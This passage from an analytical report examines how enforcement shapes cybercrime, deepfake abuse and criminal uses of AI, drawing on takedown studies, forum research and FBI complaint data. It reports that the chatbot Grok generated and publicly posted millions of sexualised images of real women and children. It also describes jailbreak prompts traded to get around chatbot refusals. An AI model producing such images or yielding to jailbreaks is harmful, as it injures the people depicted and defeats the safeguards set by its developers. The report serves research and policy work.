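The number of attacks recovered even though the revived sites had lost most of their visitors, so either customers must have gone elsewhere or a few heavy users must account for many of the attacks. Two booters that together reported more than half of all attacks survived both rounds of takedowns.

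The campaign did persuade some people to leave. Of the booters seized in December 2022, 23 never returned, and one operator later offered the site's source code for sale. The NCA also ran fake booters that let people register and then warned them about the law. HackForums users had once dismissed the British police as incompetent, but some now discussed their chances of arrest.

### Where drug sellers go

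When police close a darknet market, its sellers and buyers usually move to a rival. In 2014 an international operation, Onymous, closed several markets at once. Research cited by Collier and colleagues found that it reduced the number of active dealers for about two months but had no lasting effect on the trade.

In 2017 the Dutch police used displacement to their advantage. They secretly took control of a market called Hansa and ran it for 27 days. Meanwhile the FBI closed AlphaBay, the largest market, without announcing it, so that users would suspect an exit scam and look for another market. Many went to Hansa. The police had switched off the encryption of private messages there and collected 10,000 postal addresses, according to IDPC's *Crypto-market enforcement* (2018).

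*Lost in the Dream?* (van Wegberg and Verburgh, 2018) examined all 220 sellers who joined a surviving rival, Dream Market, that July and August. Half had previously sold on AlphaBay, 2% on Hansa and 8% on both. The other 40% had no traceable history. Some of these were probably real newcomers, but arrivals without a history kept rising after the police revealed that they had been running Hansa, while arrivals of known Hansa sellers stalled. The paper suggests that many established sellers had dropped their old names and started again.

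That would be a real loss, since buyers choose sellers by their ratings. But Hansa was much smaller than AlphaBay, so few of its sellers would have appeared on Dream Market in any case. The study also ended after two months, too soon to show how many sellers rebuilt their business.

The closure of Archetyp in June 2025 looked more like the older pattern. Fares reports in *An archetypal drug market* that the site had more than half a million active users and 17,000 listings. Police led by Germany's federal force seized its servers, froze €7.8 million and arrested eight people, including the suspected founder. Within hours, sellers were back on forums looking for their customers.

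Sellers could return so quickly because they could take their reputations with them. A seller can sign a message with a cryptographic key that nobody else has, which proves to buyers that the same person owns the old and new accounts. The police at Hansa had made it risky to reuse a key, because it could link a seller's new account to everything the police had recorded.

Many of Archetyp's users moved to Abacus, which vanished within weeks with its customers' money. TRM Labs' *Abacus Market Conducts Likely Exit Scam* suggests that Abacus's operators fled because the largest market becomes the next target for the police. The raid on Archetyp may therefore have led to the closure of both markets, even though Abacus's operators shut it down themselves.

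Darknet market sales have still risen continuously since 2022, according to MEXC's *Chainalysis Reports Highlights the Evolution of Illicit Activities in the Darknet Market*. This total is a poor measure of the raids' effect because most of the sales are on Russian-language markets, which Western police can rarely reach. Western trade could shrink without changing the total much.

### Why a popular supplier may not be a control point

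Police look for control points, but a supplier with many criminal customers is not one if they can easily replace it.

McColo, a hosting company in California, housed the servers that controlled several of the world's largest spam botnets. In November 2008 its internet providers disconnected it after the journalist Brian Krebs showed them evidence of what it hosted. Worldwide spam fell by roughly two thirds almost immediately, but returned to near its old level within about four months. The hijacked computers that sent the spam were still infected, so the spammers only needed new servers to command them.

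Payment services are harder to replace, as spammers found when card networks acted against their banks. When PayPal closed accounts linked to the booter vDOS, only 11% of the customers who had paid through PayPal switched to bitcoin, according to research cited by Collier and colleagues. Displacement fails when switching takes more effort than people are willing to make. A teenager who wants to disconnect an opponent in a game may not bother to learn how to buy cryptocurrency, while a drug seller who lives off the trade will go to much more trouble. Even after PayPal acted, vDOS probably remained profitable until police arrested its operators.

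The 2024 police action against the ransomware gang LockBit aimed partly to undermine its partners' trust in it. In February, police from several countries, led by Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA), took over the gang's servers and used the gang's own website to publish information about it. Vu and colleagues note that LockBit was back within a week. In May the NCA named a Russian man as the gang's leader and said that LockBit's monthly attacks in Britain had fallen by 73% since the operation. The NCA was assessing its own work, but the fall is plausible, because partners would have had good reason to leave a gang whose records the police now held.

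Smaller gangs soon filled the gap. Displacement restored the number of attacks worldwide, but ransom payments stayed below their 2023 peak.

### The race between patching and attack

Fixing a flaw in software protects its users from any attacker, including those the police cannot arrest. But publishing a fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new, work out what was wrong and attack anyone who has not yet updated.

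Suppose a million servers have the same flaw and, once a fix is released, their owners update half of the remaining vulnerable servers every two days. If attackers need six days to develop a working attack, 125,000 servers are still vulnerable when it is ready, compared with 500,000 if they need only two days. If they knew about the flaw before the fix was released, they can target all one million.

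The last case nearly happened in October 2026, with two flaws in PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use. The flaws, together called PHP2Shell, let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. Security researchers had found them with the help of OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026).

PHP's developers scheduled emergency fixes for 21 October, but word leaked before then. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) collects advice from that day, including temporary settings that might reduce the risk. When asked whether one such setting would be enough, a PHP developer replied that only updating would work, adding, "I sadly know too much." TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily restricted access to their sites.

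Amazon's network of decoy servers recorded an attempted PHP2Shell attack on 17 October, four days before the fixes came out. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports "mass activity" soon after the release and notes that many servers run outdated versions of PHP.

Yet by 26 October nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. The confirmed successes included attacks on decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable. Both reports can be true if most of the activity was scanning or failed attempts. The threat feed OffSeq also lists break-ins to real systems, including devices made by the security company Palo Alto Networks, and estimates that millions of servers remained vulnerable.

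The rapid response probably prevented some harm, though nobody can observe how many attacks would have succeeded without it. Criminals may also have lacked the time or means to profit from so many servers at once, since ransomware gangs already had more access to company networks than they could turn into payments. And some intruders may have installed hidden ways back in, which owners could discover months later.

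Further flaws emerged after the first fixes, and each new fix requires the same owners to update again. On 26 October, *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported a flaw that would not get an emergency fix. OffSeq lists it as affecting only unusual configurations. Another related flaw followed in November, according to *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026).

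Two other cases from 2026 show how the timing can vary. In July, researchers disclosed a flaw in WordPress, a popular program for building websites. According to Elastic's *wp2shell hits WordPress*, scanning began immediately and tools for exploiting the flaw were public within hours. In the spring, attackers targeted a flaw in cPanel, which hosting companies use to manage websites. MacDonald's *Field Notes* describes 17 days of discreet probing before its maker disclosed the flaw. Attackers have a reason to hurry once a flaw is public, but those who know about it earlier have a reason to be discreet, because a large attack would alert the defenders.

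### What the police cannot reach

Safe havens such as Russia limit both arrests and takedowns. Naming LockBit's alleged leader, for example, did not lead to an arrest. Offenders can also move their infrastructure. In December 2022, 88% of the booter domains that police seized had been registered in the United States. In May 2023 the share was 69%, although police seized only 13 domains that time. Vu and colleagues warn that takedowns get harder as operators move to other countries or to hidden services.

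Many losses are also too small to investigate individually. A fraudster who takes £50 from each of 20,000 people makes £1 million. If the victims are spread evenly across 40 police forces and only one in seven reports the fraud, each force receives about 70 complaints, worth about £3,600 in total, and may not realise that they are connected. No single force has much reason to start an expensive international investigation, although the whole crime would justify one.

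Booters benefit from the same problem. An attack typically lasts five to ten minutes, and the victim is often a gamer at home. Police also believe that many customers are children, so they prefer warnings to prosecutions. According to Van Wegberg, the Dutch police similarly wrote to or visited some darknet users to tell them they had been identified, but did not arrest or prosecute them.

Arrests can reach only a small part of a large market. By Van Wegberg's count, none of the five major operations against darknet markets between 2011 and 2019 involved more than about 17 arrests. American officials said that one market, AlphaBay, had 40,000 sellers.

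### Does enforcement limit misuse or only shape it?

In the takedown studies, most of the measured effects faded within three months. The studies measure what one more operation adds to existing policing. They cannot show how much crime there would be if offenders had no enforcement to fear, so they do not establish that enforcement as a whole achieves little.

Comparisons between countries are less precise but more useful for judging whether the constant risk of arrest limits crime. The largest darknet markets and many ransomware gangs operate where the police threaten them less. These places differ in other ways too, but the pattern suggests that the risk does limit some crimes, including those that a single raid hardly affects.

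Individual operations mostly change how crime is carried out. They have pushed booters from PayPal to cryptocurrency, from a central forum to scattered chat channels, and from American domain registrars to foreign ones. Each move makes a service harder for a casual customer to find, use or trust. Vu and colleagues argue that making booters so inconvenient that only skilled people could carry out denial-of-service attacks would itself be a success. Attackers would again need some of the skill that packaged services made unnecessary.

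This strategy depends on offenders needing a service that someone has to keep running. Police can seize a booter's domain or a market's servers, and a bank can close an account, but neither can remove copies of Mirai's code or the FGC-9's design from thousands of private computers. When someone downloads a tool and uses it alone, the authorities have no supplier to shut down, though they can still deter or arrest the user and help protect the targets.

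## Sexual images made with open AI models

Someone who downloads an AI image model can make a sexual picture of a classmate without paying a supplier or dealing with another offender. Most of the limits on other kinds of misuse are weak or absent here, so these images are the strongest counterexample to the claim that misuse of open tools stays marginal.

### The missing limits

The desire to make sexualised images of real people is common. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) studied public requests to Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, in February and March 2026. Of the users in the sample who got an image from Grok, 4.2% had asked for and received at least one sexualised image of a real person. These users are not typical of the whole population, but would-be terrorists are far rarer than people who want such images.

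People wanted such images before AI, but someone had to edit each one by hand. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) examined an anonymous forum where people trade these images. Between June and November 2025, users posted 17,702 requests, and only 62 got a reply that supplied something. Some people may have received an image in another way, but the gap is so large that volunteers' labour was evidently a bottleneck. Software that anyone can operate removes that bottleneck.

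A single image can do serious harm. A pupil who wants to humiliate a classmate needs only a few others to see the picture, whereas a troll farm needs a large audience. Fontana and colleagues cite interviews with 75 people about sexual image abuse, in which the harms included isolation and broken relationships. The offender also has no money to collect, so cashing out is not an obstacle.

Many offenders have little reason to fear arrest. More than 95% of the posts on the forum were anonymous. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a US law enacted in May 2025, made it a crime to publish such images, but Medeiros and colleagues point out that it does not cover people who request them, teach others to make them or supply the tools. When one user asked whether the law had led to any arrests, another replied that it had not. A pupil who passes an image around a school is easier to identify, but the police may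 not want to prosecute someone so young.

### Add-on files for particular people

An open image model usually cannot draw a particular private individual. Hobbyists get around this with add-ons, which are small files that adjust the model to depict one person, object or style. Making one takes a modest number of photographs, a good home computer and little time. Once someone shares the file, others can use it without repeating the work. The model runs on the user's own computer, so no company sees the request or can refuse it.

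*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found that one large hosting site had 34,439 files for depicting real people, most of them add-ons. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022, an average of about 430 times each. In a separate survey of the site, *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) found 33,804 such files, 15% of those it examined.

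Hawkins and colleagues looked more closely at 2,083 files from this site and another, and found that 96% depicted women. Uploaders labelled the people "celebrities", but some were hardly famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

The number of downloads does not show how many sexual images people made. Uploaders tagged only 14.5% of the files as "sexy", and some users presumably wanted ordinary portraits. But the site prohibited sexual images of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to hide what a file was for. A user can also make thousands of images with one downloaded file.

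Money probably motivated few of the makers. Tips for all the files totaled roughly $1,500, or about four cents per file, though some makers may have earned more elsewhere. Almost half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared just one file, though one person had uploaded 975.

Better open models seem to have increased the supply. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when a new family of open image models came out. By December, 44% of the site's new add-ons for those models depicted real people.

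Beginners also get help from more experienced users, as builders of printed guns do. Of 172 named forum users who posted images they had made, 71 had first taken part in some other way. Forty of those 71 had been in contact with someone who shared guides or answered technical questions. Medeiros and colleagues consider these teachers a good target for intervention. However, they do not report how many people had the same contact and never made an image, so the teaching may have mattered less than it appears.

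### Children and schools

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, has counted AI-made material since 2023. The table combines figures from the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026), Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026), The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) and InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026).

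| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports containing realistic AI-made material | 193 | 491 | – |
| AI-made still images | about 7,000 | 4,512 | 6,310 (January to June) |
| AI-made videos | 13 | 3,443 | – |
| Children reporting a suspected fake of themselves | – | 397 | 420 |

The 2024 figure for still images is an inference. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports a total of 8,029 images and videos in 2025, up 14% on the year before, and nearly all of the 2024 total must have been still images. Still images therefore fell by about a third in 2025 and then rose sharply. Swings like this may partly reflect which sites the analysts examined, but the growth in video is probably too large to be explained this way.

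AI-made material is still a small share of the total, as IWF acknowledges. Its staff confirmed 312,030 reports of all kinds in 2025, according to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026), and the 491 with realistic AI material were about 0.16% of these. This small share does not show that AI adds little harm, because the 420 children who reported suspected fakes might not have been victims at all without AI. Some offenders can now start from an ordinary photograph.

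The IWF also argues that AI-made material raises the risk that offenders will abuse children in person. Image counts cannot be used to test this claim. They combine the output of open and closed tools, so they do not show how much of the increase is due to open models either.

Hawkins and colleagues (2025) cite two surveys of young people. In the United States, 15% of high school students had heard about a sexual deepfake, or realistic fake, of someone associated with their school. In Britain, 13% of teenagers had "experienced" a sexual deepfake, which may include having seen one. Neither figure is the share who are victims, because many young people can hear about or see the same image. Both surveys predate the newest tools.

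Press reports give a much lower count. Medeiros and colleagues cite incidents at nearly 90 schools in 28 countries since 2023, with at least 600 victims. Far more than 90 schools must have had a case for 15% of American students to have heard of one, so most incidents probably never become public.

### Grok

On 29 December 2025, X introduced a feature that let users ask Grok to alter real photos. People used it to make women and children in photos appear undressed or in sexual poses, and Grok posted the results publicly. X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical restrictions on 14 January, according to Newswav.

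The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) estimates that Grok posted 4.4 million images in nine days, at least 1.8 million of them sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made over 11 days, and estimated that 3 million of the total were sexualised, including 23,000 of children (Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*). The figure for children is based on about 100 sampled images, so sampling error alone could make it about 20% too high or too low. The group did not assess whether the people shown had consented (Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*).

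The restrictions did not end the abuse. Fontana and colleagues analysed 50,041 public conversations from the following February and March in which Grok had produced an image. In 3% of them, a user had explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had complied. The images in another 1,436 conversations were gone by the time of the analysis, perhaps because moderators had removed them. Even if all of those were abusive, the share would be below 6%.

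In the January sample, 65% of images were sexualised. Abuse on X probably fell a great deal, but the two percentages are not directly comparable because the campaign group counted every sexualised image, whereas Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests involving real people. Engadget also notes that the separate Grok app reportedly still undressed people after the restrictions on X.

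A few users were responsible for much of what remained. In the sample, 170 repeat users, a fifth of the 839 offenders, accounted for 56% of cases, and the nine most active accounted for 20%. The developer of an open model cannot suspend such users, as a company running a hosted service could, because they don't need an account to use the model.

### Open weights or an easy interface?

Grok's image model is closed, so abuse on this scale did not require open weights. Fontana and colleagues emphasise how few steps it took. Previously, a user had to find a tool, obtain a photo of the target, make the image privately and post it somewhere. On X, the photo was often already there, and a single public request was enough to generate and post the image.

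Simple apps had already shown that convenience matters. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) notes that one "undressing" app from the 2010s had more than 95,000 active users, although the technology was much cruder then. Current apps need only an uploaded photo and a few minutes. As with the Kia and Hyundai thefts, many more people offend when doing so takes almost no effort.

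Enthusiasts often prefer open models. On the anonymous forum, three quarters of requests for tools or other resources were for ones that help people make images independently, and 30% of reactions to links for commercial apps were negative. But even there, Grok accounted for 13% of model mentions, slightly more than the best-known family of open image models.

Counts of images are also biased towards the view that the interface matters most, because researchers could see the images Grok posted but cannot see those people make at home with open models. The total from open models could be much larger than anyone knows.

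Open weights also contribute to the harm less directly. App developers can build on an open model without permission, so some of the easiest tools may depend on one. People can turn to an open model when a closed service refuses their requests. X restricted Grok for all its users 16 days after the feature appeared, but nobody can do this to copies of an open model, which makes the abuse harder to stop. Still, the easy interface probably explains more of the sudden scale of the abuse than open weights do.

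### What removals and laws have achieved

In May 2025 the large hosting site banned files designed to depict real people, after new regulations and pressure from payment companies, according to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025). Payment companies can't put the same pressure on hobbyists who share files for free, because hobbyists don't need to accept cards.

*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* reports that around 5,000 of the files, about 15% of the number found in its survey, soon reappeared on another host. Many others must still be on private computers, but the files became harder for newcomers to find. Guides on the anonymous forum linked to add-ons for only 141 women, and one user complained that they could not find files for two celebrities. Discussion of tools on the forum rose briefly in July and August. Medeiros and colleagues suggest that the ban may have pushed people there,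 but their data start in June, so they cannot compare the forum before and after the ban.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, tried to measure the effect of two other events. The US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 28 April 2025, and one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes closed a week later, after a service provider dropped it. The researchers followed three other sites that host such material. To predict what would have happened on each site without the two events, they built a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of the site's other pornographic categories that had followed the same trend as the deepfakes before the events.

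Activity rose above the prediction on all three sites. One site's deepfake section had 737 more posts a week than predicted, another's AI category had 103 more, and the third's request board had about 3,300 more. In a sample of 1,000 threads from that board, 86% began with a request for a fake sexual image, and most of the targets seemed to be private individuals, such as girlfriends, colleagues and classmates.

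These results are good evidence that the two events did not suppress the activity, but weaker evidence that they increased it. On the first site, the rise began before the House vote. AI tools were also improving, which could by itself have made AI categories grow faster than other pornography. The Act's requirement that platforms remove reported images did not take effect until May 2026, after the study ended.

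Some apps give users free credits for recruiting others. Medeiros and colleagues found referral links in two thirds of the 3,683 posts that mentioned such apps in six online communities. In October 2025 the operator of the most-mentioned app gave itself the right to cancel users' credits, and mentions of the app fell sharply. This suggests that much of the promotion depended on the rewards, although some users moved to other apps. App stores could also restrict these apps, but investigators have found more than 100 of them in Apple's and Google's stores.

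The European Union has banned the tools themselves. Since 2 December 2026, its AI Act has prohibited anyone from selling, supplying or using an AI system that makes realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. It also prohibits systems that make child sexual abuse material. Companies face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky (2026), *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Providers can keep a system on the EU market if it has adequate safeguards against such uses (Kitson (2026), *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*).

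It is too early to measure the ban's effect. *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (Techkoll, 2026) reports that the European Commission's guidelines are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027. The threat of fines gives companies such as X a strong reason to block these requests. Open models are a harder case because users who download one can remove the developer's safeguards. Britain also targets individuals. InternetUA reports that it is illegal there to adapt or distribute a model for making child sexual abuse images, and that developing one for hyper-realistic images carries up to five years in prison.

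## How criminals have used AI so far

Anyone can use AI to make a sexual image of a classmate in minutes, but fraud and hacking usually take many more steps, and AI may help with only some of them. Laboratory tests can show what a model can do, but researchers learn what offenders do with AI by reading criminal forums, counting victims' complaints and investigating attacks. Each source covers different people. Beginners and small-time fraudsters talk on open forums, while most of what is known about skilled gangs and state hackers comes from investigations.

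### A gang in a box, or "vibercrime"

Hughes and colleagues describe two ways AI could change cybercrime. In the more dramatic one, which they call the Stand-Alone Complex, criminals sell a "gang in a box", software that does most of a gang's work using AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. One buyer could then run a whole criminal business. Such businesses would soon compete for the same servers, infected devices and customers, as Mirai's operators did.

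The more modest scenario is "vibercrime", named after "vibe coding", which means describing a program in ordinary language and letting an AI write it. In this scenario, offenders use AI for code and routine tasks, but the business of cybercrime stays much the same. More beginners might join and produce a glut of fragile tools they don't understand.

To see which was happening, the researchers used CrimeBB, a collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They searched for words such as "GPT" and "Claude" and kept the 97,895 threads started between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025. Software sorted these threads by topic, and two researchers analysed 3,203 in detail. One of the two also read more than 20,000 others. The team later extended the set to 10 July 2026, bringing it to 175,290 threads, and analysed a new sample of 575.

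An AI model picked 2,603 of the 3,203 threads by looking for discussion of AI-written code, and the other 600 came from random sampling. The AI-picked threads alone would have made coding look like the main use of AI, but the random samples showed that other uses were far more common.

### Why beginners preferred ready-made scripts

AI did little to lower the skill barrier for beginners. Until the end of 2025, forum users who wrote code with AI mostly used it in place of web searches and cheat sheets. Many of the success stories came from legitimate jobs or hobbies. Users who could already program said AI saved them time, but that a person needs to know what to ask for and how to spot mistakes.

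A beginner who cannot do this is better off with a ready-made criminal script. These are for sale on the forums, and sellers often give them away once they become less effective. Somebody has already made these scripts work, and other users can help with them. Suppose a beginner succeeds 30% of the time with a ready-made script, 20% with one that an AI wrote, and 1% with neither. The AI would look very useful in a test that compared it with having no help, but it provides no uplift to a beginner who can get the ready-made script.

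Hughes and colleagues found that newcomers also value belonging to a group of hackers, as much as the knowledge they gain there, and a chatbot cannot offer that sense of belonging. Experienced members can be harsh about AI-made tools. When one user explained how to use DeepSeek R1 to disguise malware, another replied that methods like this would make a security analyst's job very easy.

Several sellers have offered "dark AI" chatbots, such as WormGPT, that supposedly have no restrictions and specialise in crime. Forum users asked for free access and speculated about what these chatbots could do, but researchers found no significant evidence that beginners had made working malware with them. The apparent developers of one such product admitted in 2024 that it was just an unrestricted chatbot. They had built it on GPT-J 6B, a small open-weight model that anyone could have used instead.

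In January 2026 forum users began using Anthropic's Claude for coding on a large scale, around the same time as the software industry. They used it mainly for the ordinary programming that an illegal business needs. Beginners still complained that they could not get useful results. Others announced that they had finished a program with AI, then complained that they could not make money from it, so writing the code was evidently not what had been holding them back.

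AI did help skilled offenders, and a more productive developer can serve more customers. But coding is a small part of most cybercrime businesses. If it takes 10% of a gang's working time, an AI that did all of it instantly would let the gang do only about 11% more work (1 / 0.9 = 1.11).

### Search fraud, bots and romance scams

AI made more difference to schemes that earn little per attempt and therefore need huge volume. One example is search fraud, in which people create low-quality websites, push them up Google's rankings and collect advertising money. They now fill these sites with AI-written text. But many users complain that income has fallen since 2024, partly because people ask chatbots instead of searching and partly because Google answers some questions with its own AI summaries. If each page earns half as much, a site owner needs twice as many pages to keep the same income.

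People who run fake social media accounts use AI to make the accounts' behavior less predictable, because platforms often catch such accounts by looking for repeated wording or timing. Avoiding a ban still takes a lot of manual work. Since January 2026, forum users have also talked more about racks of mobile phones that make fake accounts look as though they belong to separate people.

Romance scammers use AI to talk to more victims at once or to deceive a few victims more convincingly. One forum user, who sells sexual content under a false identity, claimed to answer customers in a cloned voice and, if they were still suspicious, to make live video calls with a fake face. Others reported that AI had hurt their business because some potential victims now prefer chatbot companions and many have become warier from seeing so much generated content. A few users concluded that human attention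 was becoming more valuable.

Hughes and colleagues found almost no discussion of AI agents that run the logistics of crime, such as setting up servers, managing botnets or cashing out. They saw little sign of AI doing the work of a whole gang, and even the widespread use of AI for coding had not changed the economics of cybercrime much.

### AI at six stages of fraud

A second forum study, *All the Pieces Matter!*, shows more precisely where people talk about AI. Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine fraud-related communities on Dread, a forum on the Tor network, covering February 2018 to January 2026. They assigned each community to one of six stages of fraud, then searched for 32 AI-related terms.

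| Stage | Main subject | Posts and comments | AI mentions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Hacking tools and malware | 65,332 | 682 | 1.04% |
| Data acquisition | Stolen cards and personal data | 102,059 | 96 | 0.09% |
| Technique | Methods of fraud | 171,290 | 286 | 0.17% |
| Identity forgery | False documents | 16,645 | 30 | 0.18% |
| Execution | Getting past banks' defences | 6,467 | 3 | 0.05% |
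| Extraction | Laundering and cash-out | 11,231 | 5 | 0.04% |

People rarely discussed AI in any of the communities, even those where they discussed hacking tools. Only eight of the 1,102 mentions came from the last two stages, but those communities are also small. At the average rate of the three middle stages (0.14%), they would have produced about 25. The gap is real, but a couple of people who posted often about AI could have closed it.

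The low figure for extraction fits the evidence that cash-out is a bottleneck that AI has not eased. A chatbot that can write a convincing letter still cannot supply a money mule or a bank account that will pass a fraud check. But the figure alone does not show that cash-out is the bottleneck, because AI could be equally useless at a step that does not limit criminals.

The typical post about extraction received four comments, compared with two or three at the other stages. Sundriyal and colleagues suggest that people need more advice on extraction because laundering problems differ from case to case and mistakes are expensive. If AI became important to carrying out fraud, they expect it would appear first at this stage. That is plausible, since a chatbot can give detailed advice on an individual case.

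Few people on Dread seem to cover the whole chain. Of 50,761 accounts, 72% posted about a single stage, and only 89 were active in all of the last three stages and at least one earlier stage. A gang in a box would therefore need a combination of skills that few people have.

### Why talk is a weak guide to use

A search for AI terms also counts jokes, warnings and news stories, so a mention does not mean that anyone used AI. The search can also miss people who did use it, because someone with a profitable method has good reason to keep it from competitors and the police.

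People also discuss a topic more when it is new to them. In Dread's hacking community, posts about AI received no more comments than other posts. In the communities that deal in stolen data, where AI came up less often, posts about AI typically received eight comments, compared with four for other posts. Discussion can even fade because a method works. Hughes and colleagues found that threads about automated article writing peaked early and then declined, and they think this may be because users had worked out how to do it.

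In response to the worry about secrecy, the researchers reasonably argue that if AI tools that automate hacking worked well, people would probably be selling them by now, as they do malware kits and booters. They found no such market. This is good evidence about cheap tools with many potential buyers, but weaker evidence about methods that earn more if kept private, or about groups that never advertise. Both studies cover forums that anyone can join, so they largely miss invitation-only groups and states, and some users may have moved to Telegram or Discord.

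### What victims report

Victims' complaints can reveal crimes that nobody discusses on a forum. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) counts AI-related complaints separately for the first time. It lists 22,364 for 2025, with losses of $893 million. Based on the overall totals that PPC Land reports, these were about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses.

| Type of crime | AI-related losses, $ million | Share of losses from this crime | Share of complaints about this crime |
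|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 632.0 | 7.3% | 6.0% |
| Business email compromise | 30.3 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Fake technical or customer support | 19.5 | 0.9% | 1.2% |
| Romance fraud | 19.0 | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| Employment fraud | 12.6 | 3.5% | 2.8% |
| Ransomware | 0 | 0% | 0.4% |
| All types | 893.3 | 4.3% | 2.2% |

In business email compromise, a fraudster poses as a manager or supplier and asks a company to send money. AI can write the email or clone the manager's voice. In investment fraud, criminals use fake videos of celebrities and chief executives as endorsements, and AI lets them hold thousands of conversations that all look different. These uses fit the forum evidence that AI helps more with deceiving people than with breaking into computers. The zero for ransomware is weak evidence, because only 16 ransomware complaints mentioned AI and most victims would not know how an intruder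 had written the malware.

The average AI-related loss was about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. Most of this difference comes from the type of crime. Investment fraud causes large losses with or without AI, and it accounts for 71% of AI-related losses. Within investment fraud, the average was about $145,000 for AI-related complaints and $118,500 overall, a much smaller gap.

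These figures could be too low, because many victims cannot tell that a message or voice came from a machine. They could also be too high, because the FBI counts complaints that contain "AI-related information", which might include a scam that merely promised profits from an AI trading program. The gap between $632 million and the total of more than $8 billion for investment fraud would look the same if most of these frauds had not used AI, so it does not demonstrate, as the FBI argues it does, that many victims don't realise AI was involved.

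The Consumer Federation of America has a higher estimate of AI-enabled losses, $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific. That is 4.3% of the group's estimate of losses from all online crime, the same share as in the FBI's figures. The group seems to have scaled up both FBI totals by the same factor, so its estimate is not independent evidence of AI's share.

None of this shows how much harm AI added, since many victims might have lost money to a human fraudster anyway. Losses to investment fraud grew by $2.1 billion in 2025. Even if AI caused all of the AI-related investment losses, they would account for only 30% of that growth. The true share could be higher if victims often fail to notice AI, but losses grew almost as much in 2024, by $2.0 billion.

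### Intrusions by more capable groups

Investigations of individual attacks suggest that skilled groups have gone further than forum users. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed what it called the first reported espionage campaign orchestrated by AI. As Hughes and colleagues describe it, the attackers used AI to coordinate common open-source hacking tools and work on a larger scale, not to invent new methods. Outside researchers questioned the claim that the attack was 90% autonomous, and one critical article pointed to a high failure rate. But failures matter less when attempts are cheap. If AI cut the cost of each attempt to a tenth and halved its chance of success, each success would cost a fifth as much.

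The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes a 2026 criminal campaign that Google's threat intelligence group investigated. A gang seeking money used a team of AI agents to steal thousands of passwords and other login credentials in less than six hours. No comparable tool appears in either forum study, so studying forums can miss capable groups that automate part of an attack.

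Botnets were stealing credentials in bulk well before modern AI, but defenders now have less time to respond. If owners update half of the remaining vulnerable servers every two days, they will have updated only about 8% after six hours. Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, expects criminals to favour attacks that move faster than defenders can respond.

The gang still had to make money from what it stole, and the article does not report how much it earned. Another group, TeamPCP, tampers with software packages that programmers download and steals credentials from their computers. It makes money by selling the credentials or working with extortion gangs. Stealing faster will add little to its income if those gangs are already busy.

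Some stolen credentials, however, are valuable even if attackers don't convert them into money. Attackers have taken over victims' cloud accounts to run their own AI models at the victims' expense. TeamPCP's newer malware also interferes with programmers' AI assistants, so as ordinary companies adopt AI, attackers gain new targets as well as new tools.

Reports like these have the opposite bias from forum studies, because companies tend to publish unusual cases and may gain from making them look important. A single reported campaign shows that an attack is possible but not that it is common. AI companies' reports also miss offenders who use a competitor's model or run one themselves.

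### Which models offenders choose

Most offenders on the forums choose the same chatbots as everyone else. ChatGPT was the most discussed product in CrimeBB, and mentions of Claude rose quickly in early 2026. On Dread, ChatGPT came up 375 times, compared with 109 for WormGPT and four similar products combined. Many forum users want cheap access to premium accounts, and scammers now cheat them with fake offers for Claude subscriptions.

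The main drawback of these chatbots is that they refuse many criminal requests. Users share "jailbreaks", prompts that get around the refusals, but since late 2024 these have usually stopped working within about a week. Hughes and colleagues, who are generally critical of the AI industry, concluded that the safeguards prevent much large-scale misuse by beginners. Mainstream chatbots also create a record that the police might obtain.

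Open-weight models avoid both problems because the developer cannot block a jailbreak on a user's own copy or see the requests. But the models needed powerful hardware, and forum users who tried them found them slower and much less useful than the mainstream chatbots.

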